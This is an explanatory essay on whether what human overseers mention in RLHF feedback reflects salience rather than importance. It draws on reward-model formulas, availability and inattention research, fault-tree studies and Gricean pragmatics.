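# Whether what human overseers mention reflects salience rather than importance

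## What salience and importance mean in human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements. People indicate which of a system's outputs is better, or what is wrong with one, and developers adjust the system to produce more of what those people approved of. An overseer is a person whose judgements or comments developers use in this way. An overseer who reads two answers from a chatbot may write that one of them rambles and not mention whether either is true. This omission suggests that truth mattered less in this case only if people name what matters most to them. If they name whatever was easiest to notice or recall, the omission is weak evidence, and a training method that treats it as a sign of low importance will go wrong. Psychologists and market researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did, so much of the evidence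 concerns products such as cars and fast food.

### From a judgement to a reward

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps. Developers first collect feedback on examples of the system's output. They then use that feedback to fit a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally, they train the original system to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior. The overseers take no part in this last step because the reward model scores the outputs in their place.

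Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it alongside training on worked examples and training on problems whose answers a program can check. Human feedback is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

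The usual form of feedback is a comparison: the overseer sees two outputs and picks one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as a very limited way for a person to communicate, and their survey also takes in demonstrations, corrections and remarks in ordinary language. Two of the richer forms matter here, because in both of them somebody has to choose which features to name. (A feature is any respect in which outputs can differ, such as accuracy, length or tone.)

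One case is the written critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique of two responses before giving a verdict. It found that 20 to 30 percent of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. In one example, the model rightly prefers an answer about the French Revolution but praises its structure and calls both answers factually correct, while the human critique points to historical errors in the other answer. To address this, the paper adds a bonus to the one point a model earns for the right verdict. The model gets the bonus if the main points of its critique overlap enough with those of the human critique, which means an F1 score above 0.5. F1 falls when the model misses a point the human made or makes one the human did not. If one counts point by point, a model that repeats the overseer's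 single point and adds two sound ones scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus. The bonus can therefore unintentionally penalise a model for making sound points that the overseer left out.

Human critiques are expensive, so developers collect them for only some comparisons. In the training mixture of *EnGRICH* (2026), 12,000 of 60,000 comparisons had a human critique and the rest had only a verdict.

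The other form is a scoring list, or rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion on the list, so a criterion left off the list has no term in the sum.

### Two summaries and a formula

Suppose an overseer compares two AI-written summaries of a medical paper, which reports that a drug helped patients under sixty. Summary A is short and easy to read, but it leaves out the age limit, so the drug appears to help everyone. Summary B includes the age limit but is twice as long and rather stiff. The overseer prefers A and writes, "clearer, and gets to the point."

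The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one option to another. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, describe the version in which each score is a weighted sum of features. Write $x_{A,k}$ for the amount of feature $k$ in summary A, and $w_k$ for the weight of that feature. Then

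$$r_A=\sum_k w_k\,x_{A,k}, \qquad P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards one as A pulls ahead. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores counts, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. With weighted features that difference is

$$r_A-r_B=\sum_k w_k\,(x_{A,k}-x_{B,k}),$$

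so each feature contributes its weight times the amount by which the two options differ on it.

Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the overseers' recorded choices most probable. In practice, nobody writes the features down. Lambert describes the common design as a language model with a small extra layer that computes one number from the model's final internal state. That score is still a weighted sum, but the model learns during training which quantities to sum, and they need not match anything a person would name. The version with labelled features is a simplification, but it is useful for following what happens to a feature that overseers pass over.

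### Salience, accessibility and three kinds of importance

"Salient" has two meanings. Perceptual salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings and draws attention. The length of a summary is salient in this sense because the overseer sees it before reading the summary. The missing age restriction is not, because a false sentence looks much like a true one.

Accessibility is how easily something comes to mind at the moment of answering. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2016), in *The Effect of Salience on Valuation*, distinguish it from availability because people have a great deal stored in memory but only a small part of it is ready for use at any given time. An overseer who read the medical paper last week may know about the age limit and still not think of it while comparing the summaries. A feature can be accessible because it stands out on the page, or because it has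 come up recently or often.

Importance needs splitting too, into at least three.

Considered importance is how much a feature matters to the overseer on reflection, with all the features in view. Decision weight is how much the feature influenced the judgement. Consequence is how much it affects the outcome, whether or not the overseer knows about it. For the summary that drops the age limit, the overseer might say on reflection that accuracy matters most. Accuracy had no decision weight, though, because the overseer never noticed the error. The error could lead a doctor to prescribe the drug to a seventy-year-old patient.

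Car buyers show the same pattern outside AI. In McCartt and Wells (2010), *Consumer survey about vehicle choice*, 86 percent of 928 American drivers called safety a very important consideration in choosing a vehicle, second only to quality and reliability. This answer roughly reflects considered importance. Decision weight looks different in Lund and Williams (1982), *Public opinion surveys on occupant crash protection*, a study based on interviews with new-car owners and prospective buyers. Although 90 percent were at least somewhat interested in crashworthiness ratings, respondents were influenced most by make, then price, then gas mileage when asked to pick one of 32 hypothetical cars described by ten characteristics. Consequence is separate from both, because a car's crash protection affects whether its occupants survive a crash, whatever the buyer considered. The surveys are 28 years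 apart and the choices in the older one were hypothetical, so they illustrate the gap without measuring it.

Weingarten and Hutchinson model the weight of a piece of information as its accessibility multiplied by its perceived relevance, so wholly inaccessible information has no weight, however relevant it is. When they asked people what they would pay for products such as cars and phone plans, the attributes they had drawn attention to carried more weight in the prices. Salience can therefore change people's judgements as well as their accounts of them, and a comment that names only conspicuous features may be an honest report of a judgement based on those features. Importance can also affect salience. They cite earlier findings that people tend to remember important information first and to look first at the important parts of a scene. A feature can come to mind quickly because it matters,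 so a remark that was easy to make is not necessarily trivial.

One also cannot judge how important accuracy is without knowing how inaccurate the summaries might be. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* compares five measures, including people's own ratings, all of which shifted with how widely the attribute varied among the options. Measures of importance also agree poorly with one another. In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) attribute this largely to the measures capturing different dimensions of importance.

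### When an important feature decides nothing

People can be right not to mention an important feature if the options they are comparing differ little on it. Myers and Alpert argued in *Determinant Buying Attitudes* (1968) that only a few of a buyer's many attitudes "determine" what the buyer does. In their best-known example, as Lindgren retells it in *The Convergent Validity of Selected Methods of Determinant Attribute Identification*, many consumers regard car safety as important but see no major difference in safety between models, so it does not settle which car they buy. Armacost and Hosseini (1994) state that a determinant criterion must be both important and different across the alternatives.

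The Bradley–Terry formula predicts which of two summaries an overseer will prefer from the difference between their scores. If each score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, clarity and length, accuracy contributes nothing when the summaries are equally accurate, however large its weight. An overseer who then mentions only clarity and length hasn't left out anything that affected the choice.

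Suppose summary A beats summary B by 2 points on clarity and 1 on brevity, and the overseer would, on reflection, give clarity a weight of 0.5, brevity 0.2 and accuracy 2. If both summaries are accurate, their scores differ by 1.2 and the overseer prefers A with a probability of about 77 percent. If A is instead 1 point worse on accuracy, an overseer who notices should prefer A only about 31 percent of the time. An overseer who doesn't notice will still prefer A about 77 percent of the time, and will probably write the same comment as before. Nobody could tell from the choice and the comment alone whether both summaries were accurate or the overseer had missed an error.

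This also limits how reassuring Myers and Alpert's example is. Their car buyers *perceived* no major difference in safety, but the cars may have differed in ways that buyers could not easily judge in a showroom.

Lindgren's study of students choosing among six fast-food chains suggests that importance and perceived difference together leave much of what people mention unexplained. The students rated the importance of nine features and how much the chains differed on each. These ratings are prompted reports, because the researcher supplied the features. The students also explained their actual purchases over seven weeks in their own words, which is free mention. Following Myers and Alpert's method, Lindgren multiplied importance by perceived difference. Fast service ranked third for importance, but students saw the chains as more alike on it than on any other feature, and its product was the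 lowest of the nine. Yet it accounted for 18 percent of the features students mentioned. Students rated food quality the most important feature and saw the chains as differing on it more than on almost any other, but it made up only 11 percent of mentions, compared with 32 percent for convenient location. The study cannot rule out that students were accurately reporting why they chose a chain, since a student who walks to the nearest counter despite the food is right to say "location".

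### Why an overseer might say nothing

The overseer who preferred summary A and did not mention accuracy could have had any of several reasons.

- The overseer did not notice the missing age limit. This is common enough: Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people evaluating AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, with unlimited time to look for them.
- The overseer noticed it while reading but did not recall it when the time came to write.
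- It seemed obvious to both sides. Everyone involved knows that a summary should be accurate, so why spend a sentence on it?
- Accuracy was satisfactory as far as the overseer could tell, and people tend to remark on what needs changing.
- Something felt off about the claim, but the overseer could not put it into words.
- Accuracy was irrelevant to this overseer, who wanted to judge the prose and nothing else.

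The overseer's comment is the same in all six cases, but only the last is a reason to give accuracy a low weight in general. If the overseer didn't mention accuracy because it seemed obvious, its weight may be very high, and if they missed or forgot the error, we can't infer its weight from the omission.

### Three views and what divides them

One view is that people mention what comes to mind first. The overseer wrote about clarity and length because those were vivid, and would have written about accuracy if anything had brought it to mind. Another view is that people mention what the listener needs to know. They leave out what the listener can take for granted and what makes no difference to the choice, so the listener can work out why something was omitted. A more sceptical view is that people reconstruct their reasons after the judgement. On this view, the overseer preferred summary A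 because of something they could not identify by introspection, perhaps just its length, and then composed a plausible explanation.

These views can each be true of different comments, or of different halves of the same one. They still come apart on four questions.

One question is whether the features people leave out are less important than the ones they mention. If people mention what comes to mind first, many omitted features should turn out to matter a great deal when people are given a list. If they are choosing what would be useful to a listener, an omitted feature should usually be unimportant, already understood, or the same in both options. If they are reconstructing their reasons afterward, whether they mention a feature doesn't reliably show how much it affected their decision.

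The accounts also differ on what feedback on AI output leaves out. If people mention what comes to mind first, their feedback should miss features that are hard to see, such as a wrong figure or a missing caveat. If they say only what they think a listener needs to hear, it should omit whatever everyone expects of a competent system. If they reconstruct their reasons afterward, they might mention accuracy too often, because it is a respectable reason to give for a choice they actually based on length.

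Some systems that learn a reward from human feedback update only on the features a comment names, while others also draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Those conclusions are sensible if overseers omit features on purpose, but harmful if they failed to notice them. If overseers reconstruct their reasons after choosing, even the features they name are doubtful evidence, and developers might do better to rely on the choices themselves, although salience affects those too.

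Whether better questions help depends on why the overseer didn't mention accuracy. A checklist that includes accuracy should help a lot if the overseer didn't think of it. An overseer who left it out because it seemed obvious needs to be told that the system will not assume anything left unstated. Neither may help much if the overseer is reconstructing their reasons after the fact. Finding out what influenced the choice would then mean changing one feature of the summaries at a time and seeing whether the choice changes.

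## The view that people mention what comes to mind first

On the view that people mention what comes to mind first, an overseer who writes that summary A is "clearer, and gets to the point" has noticed some features of the summaries while reading, recalled some of those when writing, and stopped when the list felt complete. A feature can be lost at any of these steps, and the overseer never compares the features to decide which matters most.

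The way to recover a feature an overseer didn't mention should depend on why it went unmentioned. An overseer who never noticed the missing age limit can't report it, even in response to a pointed question, and would have to reread the summaries. An overseer who noticed it but didn't recall it needs only a reminder. If the overseer stopped listing points too soon, asking for one more might be enough.

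### Noticing

Where people look affects how important they judge things to be. In *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality* (1975), the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske staged a conversation between two people and seated six observers around them. Two sat behind each speaker, facing the other, and two sat to the side with an equal view of both. Although everyone heard the same conversation, observers facing one speaker gave that speaker more credit for setting its tone and direction, while those at the side rated the speakers about equally. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) cite the experiment as an example of shifting attention by changing perceptual salience. In a 1978 review, *Salience, Attention, and Attribution*, Taylor and Fiske gathered similar results under the name "top of the head phenomena" and argued that people looking for a cause often settle on whatever has caught their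 attention and search no further.

These observers were answering rating questions, so the experiment shows that salience can raise the importance people assign to something they have noticed, but not that they overlook other things. Better evidence of overlooking comes from research on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on the subject, the best known by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013). Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

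Perhaps the radiologists were right to ignore the gorilla, since it has no bearing on whether a patient has lung cancer. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as skill at filtering out what was irrelevant to the match. If inattentional blindness always worked this way, people's failure to mention a feature would be fairly good evidence that it didn't matter.

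However, in another study that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the nodes, though both findings matter a great deal to a patient. The reviewers suggest that more radiologists missed the mass than the nodes because it lay outside the chest wall and they were searching inside it. The radiologists' attention followed their assigned task, which is only sometimes a good guide to importance. Changing the task also changes what people find. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings of scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

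Hults and colleagues doubt that most of these studies demonstrate inattentional blindness in the strict sense, which requires the missed object to be wholly unexpected. Radiologists know that a scan may contain incidental findings. Overseers likewise know that AI-written summaries may contain errors, so an overseer who misses one has probably divided their attention too thinly or failed to spot something rare. Inattentional blindness would lead to the same comment, but it may need a different remedy. Hults and colleagues expect experience to help when people deliberately divide their attention, but see less reason to expect it to help with truly unexpected objects. For those, they suggest a further review by people with different goals.

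### Recalling

People also notice things they don't mention. In one of the reviewed experiments, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Only four said they had noticed anything unusual, but when the researchers asked about specific findings, 13 acknowledged at least one of the two. It is unclear why the other nine acknowledged a finding only when asked. They may have needed the reminder, thought the screw wasn't worth reporting, or agreed to a leading question.

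The classic evidence on recall comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973). They proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is known as the availability heuristic. (Their "availability" is what the psychologists cited earlier call accessibility.) In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. Those asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones, but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 people judged whether the recording had contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

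The recall result bears most directly on comments, because writing down names from memory is a form of unprompted mention. People wrote down about 65 percent of the famous names and 42 percent of the others, though every name had been read out once at the same pace. Cues also affect recall. In a later experiment in the same paper, people heard pairs of words and then tried to recall the second word of each pair when given the first. They succeeded 77 to 85 percent of the time when the words were closely related, as with "knife" and "fork", and only 31 to 41 percent of the time when they were not. An overseer is therefore more likely to recall the age limit if the summaries contain a related cue, such as a mention of older patients.

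Critics have mostly attacked the further claim that people treat whatever they recall as a fair sample. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known evidence for it comes from asking 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words that start with a given letter are easier to think of. FORRT's *Availability*, the paper's entry in a replication database, lists a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 participants.

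Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, object that the five letters were unrepresentative, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place. Repeating the original procedure does not answer that objection. They measured ease of recall separately, using German words and comparing first place with second. They gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in a given place, and timed another 20 producing a single word. By both measures, words with the letter in first place were at least as easy to recall for every letter. This held even for C, which comes first in only about 10 percent of the cases where it is one of the first two letters. But when people judged how common the letters were in each place, their answers mostly followed the true proportions.

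This result counts against the idea that people judge how common things are by what comes to mind. It also shows, more directly than the original experiment did, that what comes to mind is a skewed sample.

Estimates of risk show a similar pattern. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed roughly 11 times as many people. They also report that newspapers covered violent deaths far more than diseases. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original data and later German and Swiss data. The media exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people reliably did so only in the original. Pachur suggests that people draw on deaths among people they know and consider where a remembered example came from.

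An overseer may well be able to correct for vividness, for instance by deciding that a clumsy opening sentence stuck in the mind but didn't matter much. But overseers can correct only for features they have thought of, and discounting the clumsy sentence doesn't help the overseer remember the age limit. The replication failures therefore weaken the view less than they first appear to, because they concern how people weigh what they recall, and an omission usually involves something the overseer didn't recall.

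A feature can also come to mind quickly because it matters, which is harder to reconcile with the view. An overseer who has spent years correcting dosage errors will probably think of dosage first, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves stress that ease of recall is generally a valid clue to frequency. The view can accommodate this only in a weaker form, in which how far to trust an omission depends on how much of the ease of recall came from importance.

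### Stopping

People recall items quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier work in which the number recalled after time $t$ follows a curve of the form

$$n(t)=N\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number a person could eventually produce and $\lambda$ is the speed of recall. New items arrive at the rate $\lambda(N-n(t))$, which shrinks as fewer remain. Suppose an overseer with $\lambda=0.5$ per minute gives up once new points come more slowly than one a minute. At that moment $0.5\,(N-n)=1$, so two points that the overseer could have made go unmade.

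That curve treats all the items alike. If feature $k$ comes to mind at its own rate $\lambda_k$, the chance that the overseer has thought of it by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$. For example, if the rate is 2 per minute for clarity and 0.2 per minute for accuracy, an overseer who writes for one minute has an 86 percent chance of mentioning clarity and an 18 percent chance of mentioning accuracy. After five minutes, the chance for accuracy reaches 63 percent. The weight $w_k$ that the overseer would give the feature on reflection can affect these chances only by raising $\lambda_k$.

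People are good at judging how much they can recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. The average estimate was 10.8 and the average number named was 11.7, with a correlation of 0.93 across the 16 categories. An overseer who feels there is little left to say may therefore be right about their own memory, but their list can still omit features they never noticed or can't recall without a cue. People seem to stop too soon even when they list their own objectives for a decision.

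A stronger version of this step holds that when people find it hard to think of more examples, they conclude that few are left. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), an article from Replication Index, argues that publication bias can account for all 200 significant results in a 2018 meta-analysis of this effect by Weingarten and Hutchinson, and that the only registered replication is consistent with no effect. This doesn't prove the effect is absent, but it leaves little reason to rely on it. The view doesn't depend on this effect, since overseers may stop because they are tired or have filled the box, and they would still leave out much the same things.

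### Noticing what is missing

Most of the overlooked things so far have been visible. The age limit missing from summary A is harder to notice, because nothing on the page shows that it was left out.

The classic experiment on this kind of omission comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978 and reprinted in 2012. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, in this case a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved those causes' whole share into "other". They moved only a small part of it, according to the figures that Slovic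 and colleagues give:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

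Slovic and colleagues summarize the result as out of sight, out of mind. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall.

They describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems too harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16 percent for students who saw the same pruned tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. Expert overseers may therefore catch more omissions than novices and still miss many.

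The fault-tree result also has possible explanations that don't involve memory. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. This would explain why Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a registered replication of a related experiment, supports the tendency toward equal shares but finds that it depends on context more than expected.

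Equal shares can't fully explain the table, though. The pruned tree had four categories, so an equal share was 25 percent. If the first group of students had started there and moved partway towards 46.8 percent, their answer would have fallen between the two. Instead they gave "other" 14 percent, and the mechanics' 21.5 percent was also below 25. Something else lowered both estimates, and forgetting the missing causes is a plausible explanation.

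Another possible explanation is trust in whoever drew the tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, list credibility as one of three possible explanations, alongside availability and ambiguity. The original instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, but they also called them "major" deficiencies. A reader who took that word seriously would reasonably leave little for "other". On that reading, people were assuming that the questioner had already mentioned what was important, rather than forgetting anything.

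People also find it hard to learn from absence when no list is involved. In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980), Newman, Wolff and Hearst had students work out which displays of symbols counted as "good". Students found the rule much more easily when the good displays contained a particular symbol than when they lacked it, although both rules carry the same information.

In a related experiment from *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues asked people to make a Lego structure stable enough to hold a brick above a figurine. Participants could earn a dollar, minus ten cents for each piece they added, and the cheapest solution was to take a piece away. Only 41 percent did so. When the instructions also pointed out that removing pieces was free, 61 percent did. The reminder gave them almost no new information, so the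 increase suggests that many people who weren't reminded had overlooked removal rather than rejected it. Participants could also have taken the reminder as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

These findings describe more than one effect. Neglect of subtraction may explain why an overseer who finds summary B too long might suggest headings or a short introduction before thinking of cutting a paragraph. It doesn't explain why an overseer overlooks the missing age limit, since the fix there is to add a sentence, which people think of readily enough.

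The feature-positive effect fits summary A, and it suggests that what the overseer notices also depends on the other summary. Summary B states the age limit, so the overseer can notice it there and write "B says who the drug works for" more easily than they can notice its absence from A. If both summaries leave it out, the overseer has to remember the age limit from the paper. Their choice between the summaries can't reveal the omission either, because both have it. A written comment would be most useful to developers in this case, but if the view is right, this is also where a comment is most likely to miss the problem.

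### What would count against the view

The view risks fitting any comment an overseer makes. If an overseer mentions length but not accuracy, its supporters can simply conclude that length came to mind and accuracy didn't. Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman's letter study had no independent measure of how easily words came to mind. The same objection would apply to any account that inferred ease from overseers' comments. A fair test needs to measure ease separately, for instance by timing how quickly overseers can name a fault of each kind in other texts.

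With such a measure, several results would be evidence against the view. Researchers could make an error more conspicuous without making it more serious, say by moving it from the last paragraph to the first. If overseers mentioned it no more often, salience would have less effect on what they mention than the view implies. Researchers could also plant a false caveat in one summary and remove an equally important true one from another. If the view is right, overseers should comment more often on the false caveat than on the missing one, so equal numbers of comments would be strong evidence against it.

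The strongest evidence against this view would come from reminding overseers of the features they had left out, with the summaries still in front of them. Suppose they said they had already thought of those features and decided they weren't worth mentioning. That alone wouldn't settle the matter, since people may claim afterwards to have thought of something. But if their choices and ratings also stayed the same after the reminder, forgetting would be a poor explanation of the omissions. It would be even poorer if overseers mentioned a feature only when they believed the reader didn't already know about it, while its prominence on the page stayed the same.

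## The view that people mention what the listener needs to know

On this view, overseers write comments for a reader and mention what they think the reader doesn't know. An overseer who doesn't mention accuracy may have thought of it and decided there was no need to. Similarly, people telling a friend about a restaurant rarely say that the food was safe to eat, because they expect the friend to assume it. An omission is then informative, because the overseer could have mentioned the feature and chose not to.

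### Grice's maxims

The view goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats conversation as a joint undertaking in which people expect each other to contribute whatever the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice calls this the cooperative principle and derives more specific maxims from it. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." Under the maxims of quality, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, and under those of manner, they should be clear and brief. Grice illustrates quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

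Because listeners expect speakers to follow the maxims, speakers can convey things without saying them, which Grice calls implicature. In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and the other person answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Most bank employees haven't been to prison, so the listener wonders why the speaker mentioned it. Similarly, if an overseer praised a summary for not inventing any patients, a developer would suspect that other summaries had invented some. Mentioning something everyone expects can therefore mislead readers as well as waste their time.

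Grice gives a similar defence of the second quantity maxim, but he isn't sure the maxim is needed, since a speaker who sticks to what is relevant will rarely say too much. His account then depends mostly on relevance, which he admits he finds very hard to define.

### From the maxims to an overseer's comment

Grice was writing about conversation in general. Applied to overseers, his maxims give an argument like this:

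1. The overseer writes the comment to help developers improve the system.
2. Someone who writes to help gives as much information as that purpose requires.
3. They leave out whatever the purpose doesn't require.
4. The purpose requires naming the features that matter, and doesn't require naming the others.
5. The overseer knows which features matter and how the outputs differ on them.
6. So the overseer names the features that matter and skips the ones that don't.

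Steps 2 and 3 are the maxims of quantity and relation. The other premises are about overseers, and all three are open to doubt.

The first premise assumes cooperation. Grice considered the idea that people who talk to each other have something like a contract, as two people fixing a car together might. He gave it up partly because it doesn't fit letter writing, which is a lot like filling in a comment box for unknown developers. He hoped to show instead that anyone who cares about the goals of communication has reason to follow the maxims, but he wasn't certain he could. An overseer who mainly wants to finish the queue has less reason than most to follow them.

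The fifth premise fails whenever the overseer hasn't noticed an error. Even an overseer who suspects one may face what Grice calls a clash, because the maxim of quantity calls for mentioning it and the maxim of quality forbids claims without enough evidence. Someone who finds it odd that a drug works for everybody, but has no time to check the paper, might reasonably write nothing. A developer could easily take that silence as approval.

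The fourth premise is wrong even for an ideal overseer, because developers only need to hear about the important features that they don't already know are important. The corrected premise supports a weaker conclusion, that a feature the overseer skips is either unimportant or one the overseer assumes the developers have covered.

### Choosing one feature to name

The rational speech act model turns Grice's idea into a formula. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the speaker's rule as

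$$P_S(u\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\big[\log P_L(s\mid u)-C(u)\big]\Big).$$

Here $s$ is what the speaker wants to get across, $u$ is a possible remark, and $P_S(u\mid s)$ is the probability that the speaker makes it. $P_L(s\mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who takes the remark literally will infer $s$. The logarithm of this second probability is zero when the remark leaves no doubt and becomes more negative as the remark becomes less helpful. $C(u)$ is a penalty for making the remark, such as for the effort of writing it. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best remark, and when it is small the speaker chooses almost at random among true remarks. The $\propto$ means we divide by the total over all possible remarks, so that the probabilities add up to one.

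Suppose an overseer wants to tell a colleague which of three summaries is best, but can name only one feature. The best one, C, is short and states the age limit. Summary A is short and omits the limit, and summary D is long and omits it. "Short" fits both A and C, so a literal listener has a one in two chance of picking C. "States the age limit" fits only C. If the two remarks cost the same and $\alpha=1$, then

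$$P_S(\text{age limit}\mid C)=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac23 .$$

With $\alpha=4$ the probability rises to 94 percent. If naming the age limit costs 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) more than writing "short", the extra cost cancels the advantage and the overseer is equally likely to say either.

Suppose summary B, which is long and states the age limit, replaces A. "States the age limit" fits both B and C, while "short" fits only C, so with equal costs and $\alpha=1$ the overseer mentions length two-thirds of the time. The overseer still prefers C for the same reasons. The formula includes how well a feature picks out C, but not how much the feature matters.

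People do seem to be good at this kind of choice. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, showed 206 people sets of three objects and asked them to bet on which word, such as "blue" or "circle", they would use for one of the objects. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. But the researchers supplied the words, so participants didn't have to think of the useful feature themselves, which is the step where overseers go wrong if they mention whatever comes to mind first.

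Speakers also say more than the basic model predicts. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) considers why people say "small blue" when "small" would be enough. It assumes that words fit objects imperfectly and that colour words are more reliable than size words, so adding the colour makes the listener more likely to find the right object. Similarly, "short" is hard to dispute and "clear" is partly a matter of taste, so a helpful overseer might mention length to be safe, even if it had little to do with their preference.

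In practice, developers usually know which summary the overseer preferred, and want to know what to change. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) brings the model closer to this situation because it judges a remark by what the listener then does. If a friend is about to cross a road, we want them to get across safely, whatever they end up knowing about the road. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to answers to "why?" questions, and a comment on a preference is in effect such an answer. This makes importance relevant again, because a feature is worth naming when the listener would otherwise make a serious mistake. Some systems that learn rewards from language rely on similar reasoning. For example, the system that Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) describe in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* treats a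 request for "the JetBlue flight" as evidence that the airline matters to the customer.

### What people look at and what they name

People's comments can track importance only if their attention does. Vision scientists have used photographs to test whether it does. In *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description*, Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2018) had people describe 30 scenes aloud, for 30 seconds each, and tracked their eyes. They compared where people looked with two maps of each scene. One map marked contrasts in features such as brightness, colour and edges. The other showed how meaningful separate raters found small patches of the scene when they saw them out of context.

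When people described what someone might do in a scene, meaning explained 46 percent of the variation in where they looked and visual contrast explained 34 percent. The two overlap because meaningful objects also tend to stand out. After allowing for this overlap, meaning explained 17 percent of the variation and contrast only 4 percent. When people described the scenes however they liked, those adjusted figures were 15 and 3 percent. The gap was widest for the first place people looked, so contrast doesn't seem to guide the eye before meaning does. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, a 2019 review by Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, reports the same pattern in Henderson and Hayes's original 2017 study, in which people looked at scenes to memorise them or judge their appearance. The pattern held even when people only had to rate a scene's brightness or count its bright patches.

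Researchers dispute whether these maps measure meaning. *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, by critics of the method, accepts that the maps predict where people look better than simple contrast models do, but points to limitations when they are compared with a wider range of models. One rival, a neural network trained on human eye movements, does so at least as well as the maps. Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*, reply that this doesn't make the maps a measure of contrast. A later analysis, *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features*, supports them on that point because it found that such networks themselves pick up features associated with meaning.

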